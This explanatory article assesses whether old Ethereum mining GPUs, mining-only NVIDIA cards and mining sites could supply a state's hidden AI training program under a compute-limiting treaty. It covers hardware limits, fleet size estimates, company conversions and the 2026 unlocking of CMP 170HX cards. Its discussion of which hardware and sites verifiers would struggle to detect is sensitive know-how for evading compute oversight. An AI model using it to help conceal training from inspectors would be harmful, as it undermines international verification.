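# Repurposed cryptocurrency mining hardware and facilities for AI training

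## Mining, AI training and what a treaty would try to watch

Cryptocurrency mining is the use of computers to secure a digital currency in exchange for newly issued coins. Miners used a large stock of graphics cards to mine Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, until Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. Bitcoin miners built warehouses with cheap electricity and high-capacity grid connections, and some are now converting them into data centers for artificial intelligence.

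Training an AI model, like mining, takes many chips and a lot of power. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap how much computation anyone may use for training. If a state signed such an agreement and meant to cheat, could the mining industry supply it with chips, or with buildings to put them in? A covert program is training that a state hides from the other parties, and the verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether inspectors, an agency or a rival state. For both the covert program and the verifier, the answer depends on how mining and training use a machine, and the two uses differ in almost every respect.

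### Proof of work, and why Bitcoin left graphics cards behind

Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper. Computers that do not trust one another keep copies of a shared ledger, the blockchain, and need a rule for who may add the next block of transactions. Proof of work settles the matter with a race that costs electricity. *Block Chain*, part of Bitcoin's developer guide, sets out the procedure:

1. A miner collects pending transactions and condenses them into a single value.
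2. The miner writes an 80-byte block header, which contains that value, a fingerprint of the previous block, and a number called the nonce, which the miner may change at will.
3. The miner runs the header through a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a number that looks random. Changing the nonce changes the result in a way nobody can predict.
4. If the result falls below a threshold, the target, the miner publishes the block and collects the reward. Otherwise the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

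Finding a good nonce takes an enormous number of tries, but checking one takes a single hash. Every 2,016 blocks, the network resets the target so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines have joined. Extra machines make the puzzle harder without producing more bitcoin. Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of tries per second, was about 26 quintillion in March 2018 and between 840 and 1,600 quintillion in March 2026, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

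Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, is a fixed chain of 32-bit additions, rotations and logical operations. Early miners ran it on ordinary processors and then, from autumn 2010, on GPUs (graphics processing units), programmable chips that do many simple calculations at once. Programmable chips are less efficient because they have to fetch and decode an instruction and move data for every operation. A Bitcoin mining ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) avoids this extra work because it is wired to compute only SHA-256. *EIP-1057*, a proposal to change Ethereum's mining procedure, estimates the possible efficiency gain from ASICs at about a thousandfold. Taylor (2017), a computer engineer who traced the history of Bitcoin hardware, dates the first ASIC miner to January 2013 and found that the best machines of 2017 were 8,000 times as energy-efficient as GPU miners. (This figure is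 probably higher partly because it compares new ASICs with older GPUs.) With a gap of either size, a GPU mining bitcoin soon earned less than its electricity cost.

So the machines that now secure Bitcoin are useless for AI. They cannot run any other program, let alone train a model.

### Ethash, a puzzle about memory

Ethereum's designers wanted ordinary people to be able to mine with hardware they could buy in a shop. Their algorithm, Ethash, keeps the search for a nonce but requires each try to read from a large table of data. According to the Ethereum Foundation's specification, *ethereum.ethash*, the miner first hashes the header and nonce into a short string, which determines a location in the table. The miner reads 128 bytes there and mixes them into the string, and the new string determines the next location. After 64 reads, the miner compresses the string and compares the result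 with the target.

The table is too big for the small, fast memory inside a processor. It began at about 1 gigabyte and grew by some 8 megabytes every 30,000 blocks, which by September 2022 had brought it to about 5.4 gigabytes. Each read therefore goes out to the card's main memory, and nobody can predict a location before the previous read has finished. A card can work on many nonces at once to hide the waiting, but every hash still moves 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. That sets a ceiling on speed:

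hashes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

The CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA sold only for mining, came close to the maximum hashing speed its memory bandwidth allows. According to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025), its memory can deliver 1,493 gigabytes per second, which would allow up to 182 million hashes per second. The card is rated at 164 million, or 90% of that maximum.

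A custom chip (ASIC) gains little on such a task, since it needs the same memory as a graphics card and has hardly any arithmetic to speed up. *EIP-1057* puts the possible advantage at about twofold. That was still enough to attract manufacturers. *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) notes that Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin machines, released an ASIC for Ethash in 2018. *EIP-1057* warns that ASICs may have come to secure as much as 40% of the network, but the proposal was meant to shut those machines out, so 40% is better read as an upper bound than as a measurement. Because ASICs supplied some of Ethereum's old hash rate, dividing that rate by the speed of a typical card overestimates the number of cards.

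On 15 September 2022 Ethereum moved to proof of stake in an event called the Merge. Under proof of stake, participants lock up deposits of the currency, and the network chooses which of them adds the next block. A participant who adds an invalid block risks losing the deposit. This takes almost no computation. Ethereum predicted that its energy use would fall by 99.5%, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some outside analyses support the prediction. The graphics cards, unlike the ASICs, are programmable chips with fast memory.

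### What training needs from hardware

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, works out which direction each parameter should move (the gradient), and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times, with a new batch at each step. Almost all the arithmetic is multiplication of large matrices, and the numbers can have low precision, with 16 bits or fewer each.

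The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Analysts often express the speed of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, as the research group Epoch AI does in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an NVIDIA H100, about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. An H100 running at peak speed for a day would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview of known runs, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to nearly six million H100-days at peak speed. A real run would need more because it never sustains that speed. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found in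 October that newly sold capacity was doubling every nine months.

Hash rates do not convert into H100-equivalents. In 2017, the Bitcoin network hashed as fast as 3.2 billion high-end GPUs would have, by Taylor's estimate, but it contributed zero H100-equivalents.

The conversion works for graphics cards but can mislead, because it covers only arithmetic and memory is a separate limit. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists the usual memory requirement per parameter: 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for running averages that steady the adjustments. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes before it processes any text. The CMP 170HX has 8 gigabytes, so storing the training state alone would take 140 cards.

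Engineers are bringing that number down. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the memory requirement from 16 bytes per parameter to 7 with no measurable loss of quality in its tests, though the same model would still need 62 such cards. *MegaTrain* (2026) puts the minimum for a 70-billion-parameter model at 840 gigabytes, but describes training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. No GPU can hold that much data, so most of it must be stored elsewhere and moved to and from the chip. This reduces the GPU memory needed but increases traffic over the connection, which is where mining cards are weakest.

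The links over which chips exchange data during training are the interconnect. In the simplest arrangement each chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text, and after every step the chips add up their gradients so that all copies stay identical. With N chips and gradients of total size T, a standard method of doing this has each chip send and receive

2 × (N − 1)/N × T

bytes, which for a large cluster is close to 2T. Take a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters. Its 16-bit gradients occupy 14 gigabytes, so each chip sends and receives nearly 28 gigabytes per step. The CMP 170HX has a four-lane connection of an early PCI Express generation, with a nominal speed of about 1 gigabyte per second. One exchange would take it some 28 seconds, and the chip's arithmetic would mostly stand idle. In mining the same connection hardly matters, since the table sits in the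 card's own memory and only a short header and an occasional result have to pass.

Slow links make training on scattered or outdated hardware inefficient today, but researchers are working on methods that exchange far less data. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect distributed training to let many data centers act effectively as one. Slow links are therefore a poor basis for a treaty meant to last.

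### Failures, heat and the building

The chips in a training run work in step, so one fault can stop them all. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the job suffered 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures cited in *MoFa* (2025). Failures become more frequent as the number of parts grows. *MCCL* (2026) quotes an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs the first failure would come within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Operators regularly save the model's state in checkpoints and restart from the latest one. Good automation can limit the lost time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. A cluster of old graphics cards would fail more often, because it needs many more cards,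 cables and power supplies to reach the same speed, and each of them can break.

When one machine in a mine stops, the mine loses only that machine's attempts. The Congressional Research Service notes that mines can also cut their power use faster than other large consumers. In Texas, some operators receive payments for offering to do so.

Mining and AI facilities are cooled differently. Taylor describes the standard GPU rig of the early 2010s as five cards hung in the open air above one cheap motherboard, and pictures a rack of 69 GPUs cooled by a dozen household box fans. Miners moved into warehouses for the air volume and the industrial power rates. An AI site that draws 10 megawatts normally has a large water-cooled chiller plant or an array of cooling towers.

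| | Mining | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labor | Each machine makes its own tries | All chips share one calculation and advance in step |
| Network | A slow connection is enough | Gigabytes per chip at every step |
| Interruption | Costs only the time lost | One fault can halt the job, which restarts from a checkpoint |
| Memory | Almost none for Bitcoin; 5.4 GB per card for Ethereum at the end | Hundreds of gigabytes or more, spread over many chips |
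| Heat | Outside air and fans often suffice | Chillers or cooling towers at large sites |

### What the verifier would watch

Most proposed agreements work by controlling hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and sorted the verifier's work into three tasks: keep new chips from being diverted, monitor declared sites, and find hidden ones. They consider the first two manageable. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML alone builds the lithography machines, so a verifier could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. Finding hidden sites is harder. Satellites can pick out most AI sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, though that threshold rests on one open analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined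 state could hide a site ten times as large. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on spotting buildings.

A verifier would have trouble tracking both mining hardware and mining sites. The graphics cards left their factories years before any tracking could begin, so a verifier would depend on owners to declare them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis. Electricity records can reveal a data center by its high, constant consumption, but a mine produces the same pattern. In the United States alone, the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, identified 137 mining sites. It found maximum power figures for only 101 of them, the Congressional Research Service reports, and those 101 added up to an estimated 10,275 megawatts, with individual sites as large as 500 megawatts. A verifier who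 found such a load at a known mine would still have to find out what the computers were being used for.

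## Ethereum's graphics cards after September 2022

Until the Merge, an RTX 3080, one of NVIDIA's best gaming cards, earned about $2.30 a day, almost entirely from Ethereum, and the larger RTX 3090 earned $2.80. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) describes a quick test on the day of the Merge. Mining the most profitable coin the software could find, an RTX 3090 earned about $0.65 a day and used $0.80 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Mining another coin, Ergo, directly might have left a careful owner $0.70 a day after electricity.

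Other coins were too small to replace the lost income. Mark D'Aria, who ran a business reselling used cards, estimated that Ethereum supplied 95% of GPU miners' income. The Block's *What’s left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) put daily revenue from the leading alternatives at just over $1 million, compared with about $20 million from Ethereum. As with Bitcoin, extra machines produced no extra coins, so each miner who switched reduced the others' earnings.

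### Counting the cards

Nobody kept a register of mining cards, so any count has to start from the hash rate. Tom's Hardware put Ethereum's at about 900 trillion hashes per second (TH/s) just before the Merge, the equivalent of 9.5 million RTX 3080s. The memory formula for Ethash gives nearly the same answer. An RTX 3080 reads 760 gigabytes per second from its memory, and at 8,192 bytes per hash that allows 93 million hashes per second, or 9.7 million cards for the whole network. (Miners often ran the memory a little above its rated speed.)

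Tom's Hardware thought the true number was nearer 20 million because many miners used older, slower cards. In the extreme case, if every card had been AMD's RX 580, a mid-range model from 2017 whose memory allows about 31 million hashes per second, the network would have needed around 30 million of them.

The ASIC share of the hash rate has to be deducted, but its size is disputed. *EIP-1057*'s 40% is an upper bound. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) describes Ethash ASICs as "not prominent", though at least one listed company, BIT Mining, mined Ethereum with ASICs and no graphics cards. The table shows both ends of the range.

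| | All RTX 3080 | All RX 580 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards needed for 900 TH/s | 9.5 million | 30 million |
| Speed per card at 16 bits | 59.5 trillion FLOP/s | 6.2 trillion FLOP/s |
| Whole fleet | 570,000 H100-equivalents | 190,000 H100-equivalents |
| Fleet if ASICs supplied 40% of the hash rate | 340,000 | 110,000 |
| Memory per card | 10 GB | 8 GB |

NVIDIA also advertises higher speeds for the RTX 3080, but these apply only if the card adds up its results in lower precision than training normally uses, or if it can skip half of the numbers. The fair comparison is therefore between 59.5 trillion operations per second for the RTX 3080 and 989 trillion for the H100.

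Even the top of this range is less than 4% of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. But a covert program does not need a large share of the world's chips, and the bottom of the range, 110,000, is still almost seven times the size of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3. These cards would be a minor concern for a treaty only if a training run could use just a small part of their speed.

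### What a mining rig lacks

A typical Ethereum rig held six to twelve cards on an open frame. Each card connected to a cheap motherboard through a riser, a small adapter that uses only one of the card's sixteen data lanes. The rig had a weak processor and a few gigabytes of system memory, because mining needed no more.

A card's memory limits the size of the model it can train. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a 10-gigabyte card can hold the training state of about 0.6 billion parameters, with no room left for the text it is processing. *FlashOptim*'s 7 bytes per parameter would raise that to 1.4 billion. A larger model has to be split across several cards, which then pass intermediate results over the risers, or kept in the processor's memory, but mining rigs have very little of it.

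With the 7-byte method, a model of 1 billion parameters would just fit on one RTX 3080. Its gradients take up 2 gigabytes. To add up the gradients of eight cards by the standard method, each card sends and receives 1.75 times that amount, or 3.5 gigabytes. This takes 3.5 seconds over a single lane, which carries about 1 gigabyte per second at best. The links inside an H100 server do the same job in about 8 milliseconds.

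How much a 3.5-second exchange slows training depends on how much work the cards do between exchanges. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so an RTX 3080 running at 40% of its peak speed would process about 4,000 tokens per second. To keep the exchange to a tenth of the total time, each card would have to process about 125,000 tokens per step, or a million across all eight cards. That is a normal batch size for a model this small, so one rig could train it on 20 billion tokens in about eight days.

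Under the same rule, a thousand such rigs would need a billion tokens per step, far beyond the point where bigger batches help a model learn faster. The connections between rigs are also slower than those between the cards inside them. An ordinary gigabit network carries an eighth of a gigabyte per second, so adding up the gradients across rigs would take about half a minute. Training methods that exchange less data would relax this limit, but not the limit set by the 10 gigabytes of memory.

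An owner can recover much of the lost speed by moving the cards into servers. With each card in a full sixteen-lane slot, the exchange among eight cards would take roughly a tenth of a second. But the owner would have to buy new motherboards, processors, memory and network equipment to run what are still old gaming cards.

Those cards also use a lot of power. Matching one H100 takes nearly 17 RTX 3080s, which draw 5.3 kilowatts at their rated 320 watts each, compared with 0.7 kilowatts for the H100. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for spotting most AI sites by satellite is ten megawatts. That would power 31,000 RTX 3080s, with the combined speed of about 1,900 H100s, or it would power 10,000 actual H100s. A covert program built on mining cards would reach the threshold with less than a fifth of the computing power of one built on H100s.

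### Where the hash rate went

Some owners switched to mining other coins. Kiffer and colleagues, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, measured how many by looking for Ethereum's missing hash rate in other proof-of-work networks. They collected blocks from the main candidate networks from 1 September 2022 to 1 March 2023. Each block records how hard its puzzle was and when a miner solved it, so researchers can use the blocks to work out a network's hash rate.

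The networks use different puzzles, so their hash rates are not directly comparable. Tests of twelve popular mining cards provide a conversion by comparing each card's speed on every puzzle with its speed on Ethash. The cards made 1.7 to 2.5 times as many tries per second on Ergo's puzzle as on Ethash. Dividing Ergo's hash rate growth by the highest of these factors gives the smallest amount of Ethereum hardware that could explain it. Dividing by the median factor gives a more typical estimate.

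On 7 September Ethereum had a hash rate of 874 TH/s. On the day of the Merge, at least 358 TH/s of that, or 41%, turned up in the twenty coins that gained most. The median factors give 48%. Five coins took 98% of the minimum:

- Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016: 227 TH/s
- Ergo: 50 TH/s
- EthereumPoW, a new copy of Ethereum that kept mining: 46 TH/s
- Ravencoin: 22 TH/s
- Ethereum Fair, another new copy: 6 TH/s

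The spike lasted only a few days. By March 2023, at least 12% of Ethereum's old hash rate was still in use on these networks, or 14% using the median factors. The reward for the same amount of computation had settled at about an eighth of what Ethereum used to pay. Before the Merge, Ethan Vera of Luxor, which ran an Ethereum mining pool, had predicted that other coins could support about 100 TH/s, The Block reported. His forecast was close to the 12% estimate, which is about 105 of Ethereum's former 874 TH/s.

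The 12% figure probably overstates how many graphics cards were still mining, because the Zurich team could not distinguish their hashes from those of ASICs. Ethereum Classic, which took well over half of the arriving hash rate, uses almost the same puzzle as Ethereum did, so Ethash ASICs can mine it. An analyst quoted in Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* was already seeing ASIC owners move to Ethereum Classic before the switch.

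Some miners continued at an eighth of the earlier income. In discussion forums, Kiffer and colleagues found miners who were betting on a rise in price, wanted the heat, or believed in the cause. Cheap power also helped. Vera thought a miner needed new cards and electricity below 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to compete.

Margins shrank even for a large operator, the Canadian mining company HIVE. After the Merge, it switched about 25 megawatts of graphics cards to whichever small coin paid best. The cards still mining in June 2023 earned $60 to $80 per megawatt-hour, according to HIVE Blockchain Technologies' *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2023). By November the figure was $50 to $60. Sweden had meanwhile abolished a tax reduction for data centers, and the prices in HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial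 Condition and Results of Operations* (2024) imply that electricity at its Swedish sites cost roughly $59 to $78 per megawatt-hour before any special contracts. Before the end of the year, HIVE switched off its last 6 megawatts of mining cards, at Boden in northern Sweden, and used the power for new Bitcoin ASICs.

### Sold or scrapped

Most cards left mining, and these are much harder to trace. Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, expected about 16% of the equipment to move to other coins in the long run. He thought that industrial miners might use some of the rest for computing services, and that private miners would sell or scrap their cards. He made this forecast in the week of the Merge and did not estimate how much of the rest would be sold and how much scrapped.

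Much of the selling happened before September 2022. Between August 2021 and August 2022, the average prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60%. Prices kept falling through the summer of 2022 even when mining income temporarily recovered, and Harper had heard of many miners quitting early. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) noted that the hash rate dropped less than expected in the last hours of mining, so many others were still collecting rewards up to the final block.

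Estimates of the total value of the miners' cards at that point range from Harper's $7.2 billion to D'Aria's $20 billion, or $360 to $1,000 per card across 20 million cards. The lower end looks more plausible because so many of the cards were old.

The Block described most of Ethereum's network as individuals and small operators, whereas Bitcoin mining had become an industry of large companies. Ethereum's miners sold their cards to gamers and dealers, a few at a time. A state that wanted all these cards for a covert program in September 2022 would have had to buy them from a very large number of people.

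### HIVE and Hut 8 try AI

HIVE was an exception in both the size and the quality of its fleet. It had spent $66 million on NVIDIA GPUs in early 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptominers Repurpose GPU Farms Amid AI Hardware Shortage*. By September 2022 it owned about 38,000 NVIDIA cards, including the A4000, A5000, A6000 and A40. NVIDIA built these models for workstations and servers, and they have far more memory than most gaming cards, with 16 gigabytes on the A4000, 24 on the A5000 and 48 on the A40. A single A40 can hold the training state of a model with 3 billion parameters. If all 38,000 cards were of these models, the fleet was as fast as 3,000 to 6,000 H100s.

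Hive needed a new use for its Ethereum mining cards. Its revenue halved in the year to March 2023, from $211 million to $106 million, and it lost $236 million. The Merge and the collapse in the price of bitcoin both contributed. In July 2023 the company dropped "Blockchain" from its name, and its chief executive, Aydin Kilic, said he anticipated $100 million in annual revenue from the former Ethereum cards, as reported in Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*.

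HIVE Digital Technologies put its graphics cards into standard servers rather than running AI on mining rigs. It housed the servers in data centers with backup power and cooling, and rented the cards out through online marketplaces. HIVE described the typical customer's work as inference (running a finished model) and fine-tuning (adjusting one with a little extra training). Both can be done on a few cards, without thousands working together.

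The business grew slowly from almost nothing. In February 2023 its annualized revenue was $1.3 million, according to HIVE Blockchain Technologies' *HIVE Blockchain Q3 F2023 Results Earnings Webcast* (2023). Late that year the company had 2,600 cards in service and planned to reach 4,800, according to Bitcoin News' *Hive Digital Buys 96 Nvidia GPUs* (2023). The revenue figures for later years come from HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Achieves FY2025 Total Revenue of $115.3 Million* and the annual results that HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) published in June.

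| Year to March | Revenue from AI and similar computing | GPUs in that service |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.4 million | 2,600 in late 2023 |
| 2025 | $10.1 million | more than 5,000 |
| 2026 | $19.5 million | about 5,500 |

The last figure is a fifth of what Kilic had hoped for, and 6.5% of the company's revenue. Bitcoin supplied the rest.

Even these numbers overstate the old cards' role, because they include new chips. HIVE bought 96 H100s in early 2024 and later added H200s, a newer version with more memory. HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2025) reports about 5,000 GPUs at the company's Montreal and Stockholm sites, including the H100s and H200s, and no longer lists the A4000. So at most 13% of the 38,000 cards were in use at those sites at the time. The company's three AI sites drew 2.9 of its 401 megawatts.

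The 4,800 older cards that HIVE planned to have in service would equal between 370 and 730 H100s in computing power, depending on the mix of cards. In May 2026, HIVE switched on a cluster of 504 B200s, NVIDIA's next generation of chip after the H100. By NVIDIA's specifications, they are as fast as about 1,150 H100s. This one purchase therefore provided more computing power than all the Ethereum cards HIVE had repurposed in more than three years.

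The other cards might still have worked for a state, which, unlike HIVE, would not have to find paying customers. But a state would need the same servers, network and data-center space, and it would have to install between 6 and 13 of HIVE's old cards, depending on the model, to replace each H100.

Researchers at Columbia University trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on HIVE's A40s in Asunción, Paraguay, after spending two months adapting their code to the card. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE's Paraguay AI Infrastructure Performance Validated in Columbia University Study* (2026) announced that the A40s had matched H100s, but the Columbia researcher quoted in the release said that the results matched after adjusting for each chip's raw performance. An A40 has less than a sixth of an H100's raw speed. The A40s therefore wasted no more of their speed than the H100s did,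 but it would still take six or seven A40s to do the work of one H100. HIVE does not say whether these cards had ever been used for mining.

Hut 8, another Canadian miner often mentioned alongside HIVE, is weaker evidence. In August 2022 it installed 180 NVIDIA GPUs in a data center in British Columbia. It used them to mine Ethereum until mining ended a few weeks later, and planned to then switch them to AI or graphics rendering. Its computing services earned nearly $17 million that year, but the GPUs are unlikely to have earned all of it, since that would be more than $90,000 per card.

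Hut 8's computing revenue must have come mainly from services that didn't use its repurposed mining GPUs. In Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 Mining Corp. (NASDAQ:HUT) Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Jaime Leverton spoke of using those GPUs for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that some blockchains use, and described the GPUs as separate from the servers that Hut 8 rented out with a partner. A year later, computing services made up about a quarter of Hut 8's quarterly revenue, according to AAP's *Quarterly revenue of $17.0 million*, partly because its mining income had fallen so far. Hut 8 launched an AI rental service in 2024 with 1,000 new H100s. CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner that became one of the largest AI cloud companies, also built that business on new chips.

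### What is left in 2026

The RTX 3080 came out in September 2020 and the RX 580 in April 2017, so these cards are now up to six and nine years old, respectively. Many have run day and night for years with their memory under full load. Fans wear out first and are cheap to replace, but memory chips and solder joints cost more to repair. The number of cards that still work is unknown.

Even without extra wear, a cluster of these cards would fail often because it would need so many of them. Meta's 16,384 H100s had an unexpected failure about every three hours. Matching their speed would take 272,000 RTX 3080s, which would have a failure about every eleven minutes if each card failed at the same rate as an H100. Saving and restarting a job that often would take up a good part of the working time, unless the software could continue without the failed cards.

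Older cards are also losing software support. In 2025 NVIDIA removed the GTX 10 series, popular with miners in 2017 and 2018, from its current programming tools. AMD had dropped the RX 580's generation from its AI software years earlier. A determined user can keep using old versions of the software, but then has to adapt new training code to them. NVIDIA's 2025 tools still supported the RTX 30 series, which also has dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication that the older cards lack. The cards a covert program could use therefore resemble the RTX 3080 in the table more than the RX 580. There are far fewer than 9.5 million of them, because much of Ethereum's hash rate came from older cards.

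China would be the obvious place to look for a large stock, since it has a big trade in used electronics and limited access to new AI chips. Sellers there have offered RTX 3080s refitted with 20 gigabytes of memory, double the original amount and enough for the training state of 1.25 billion parameters. This shows that workshops can refit the cards and that people will pay for them, but it is not evidence of a stockpile, and nothing ties the refitted cards to any large training cluster.

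Price records are also inconclusive. The RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 lost 16% to 18% of their price in July 2021, shortly after China banned mining. Harper links the fall to lower mining income, although the timing might suggest that Chinese miners were selling in bulk.

To assemble 10,000 H100-equivalents from this stock, a state would have to find about 166,000 working RTX 3080s, build servers for them and supply 53 megawatts for the cards alone. About 4,400 new B200s would provide the same computing speed. If a treaty prevented the state from acquiring B200s, the old cards would be more attractive than they are now, but they would still be a slow and conspicuous substitute.

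## NVIDIA's mining-only cards: tests on the CMP 170HX

In February 2021, when graphics cards were hard to find, NVIDIA announced a separate line of cards for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). It also halved the Ethereum mining speed of a new gaming card, the RTX 3060. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) presented both steps as a way to get gaming cards to gamers.

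DatacenterDynamics suggested that NVIDIA also wanted to protect sales of its new gaming cards from the used ones that miners sell off when a mining boom ends. CMP cards have no display output, so gamers have little use for them, but AI work doesn't need a display.

Most of the line used gaming chips. According to TechPowerUp, the CMP 90HX has 10 gigabytes of memory and the same chip as the RTX 3090 Ti, with 6,400 of the chip's 10,752 cores switched on. The CMP 170HX instead uses the GA100, the chip in the A100, which was NVIDIA's main product for training AI before the H100. NVIDIA hardly advertised the card. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Is Ready To Mine Mountains Of Ethereum* reported that the company's website listed only the other four models. HEXUS reported that a reseller was asking $4,500 for the card.

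### What NVIDIA took away

NVIDIA kept what Ethereum mining needed and cut nearly everything else. The 170HX has a memory bandwidth of 1,493 gigabytes per second, close to the first A100's 1,555. Integer arithmetic, which hashing relies on, also runs at nearly full speed. But the card has 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 or 80 on an A100, and its PCIe 1.1 x4 link carries about 1 gigabyte per second. It uses 70 of the chip's 128 processor blocks, while the A100 uses 108. NVIDIA also throttled the floating-point arithmetic that training uses.

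In 2025, Xing, an independent researcher, measured how much AI work the card could still do. He connected one 170HX by cable to a mini-PC and ran two synthetic benchmarks, a stress test, a script in PyTorch (the framework most researchers use to write training code) and a language-model benchmark.

At 32-bit precision, the CMP 170HX reached 0.39 trillion FLOP/s, about one thirty-second of the theoretical speed of its active cores and barely faster than an NVIDIA card from 2007. A software workaround that avoids the instructions NVIDIA slowed down raised this to about 6.2 trillion FLOP/s. That is half the theoretical speed, because the card then takes two steps for work it would normally do in one.

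Speed at 16 bits matters more for training. The synthetic benchmarks came close to the theoretical 50 trillion FLOP/s, but PyTorch and the stress test reached only about 6.3 trillion. Xing suspects that these two handle 16-bit numbers differently from the benchmarks, and found no practical way to fix this. The lower figure is the relevant one for a covert program, because its engineers would have to rewrite much of their software to reach the higher one. At 6.3 trillion FLOP/s per card, it would take 157 cards to match the rated speed of one H100.

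### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Xing then ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in formats from 32 bits per parameter down to about 2. He measured how fast the card processed a 512-token prompt and how fast it generated 128 tokens. For comparison, he scaled down results from an A100, by the number of processor blocks for prompt processing and by memory bandwidth for text generation.

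The card reached 14% to 45% of the expected speed on prompts and 39% to 78% on generated text. The difference comes from how often the card uses each parameter it reads from memory. At 16 bits, the model occupies about 3.1 gigabytes. The card has to read all of it to generate one token, so its bandwidth allows at most about 480 tokens per second. That rate requires about 1.5 trillion FLOP/s, which even a throttled card can supply. Generating text is therefore memory-bound, meaning that memory bandwidth limits its speed.

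Processing a prompt is compute-bound because the card handles all 512 tokens together, using each parameter 512 times for every read from memory. To compute as fast as its memory supplies parameters, it would need over 700 trillion FLOP/s. Xing attributes much of the shortfall to the chip's dedicated matrix circuits, which his software apparently couldn't use.

Training resembles prompt processing because each step puts thousands of tokens through the model at once. The prompt-processing result of 14% to 45% is therefore the one to apply to training, and the card's excellent bandwidth would help little. Xing recommends the card for running small models in places without access to better hardware.

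### Training on the card as sold

Xing did not train a model or connect several cards, but his figures allow a rough estimate of what one card could train and how long it would take. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the card's 8 gigabytes can hold the training state of a model with at most 0.5 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One card running at PyTorch's 6.3 trillion FLOP/s would need 55 days, and an RTX 3080 at 40% of its peak speed would need 15 days.

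Eight cards could train a model together fairly efficiently. They would spend 30 seconds computing on each batch of half a million tokens, then 1.75 seconds adding up their gradients over the slow links. The links add relatively little time only because the cards are so slow. Together, the eight cards would be about as fast as two RTX 3080s.

### The unlocks of 2026

*All GB/s without FLOPS*, an earlier hands-on review that Xing built on, describes bypassing the limits with modified firmware as unlikely, because NVIDIA cryptographically signs the card's firmware. Xing considered a full recovery possible in theory but technically demanding and legally risky.

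Unlocking the CMP 170HX's extra memory took about a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported in August 2026 that free software raised the 8-gigabyte card's usable memory to 64 gigabytes by unlocking memory already in the chip's package. A version sold with 10 gigabytes reaches only 40.

The software also lifted most of the throttling. In July a user rented eight unlocked cards and ran many tests, which another user posted on NVIDIA's developer forum in the thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Each card reached about 163 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits in PyTorch, 26 times what Xing had measured. The results are anonymous, but the speed is plausible because it is about 80% of what 70 of an A100's processor blocks should deliver with their matrix circuits working. Six cards would match one H100's rated speed and draw 1.5 kilowatts,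 about twice as much as the H100.

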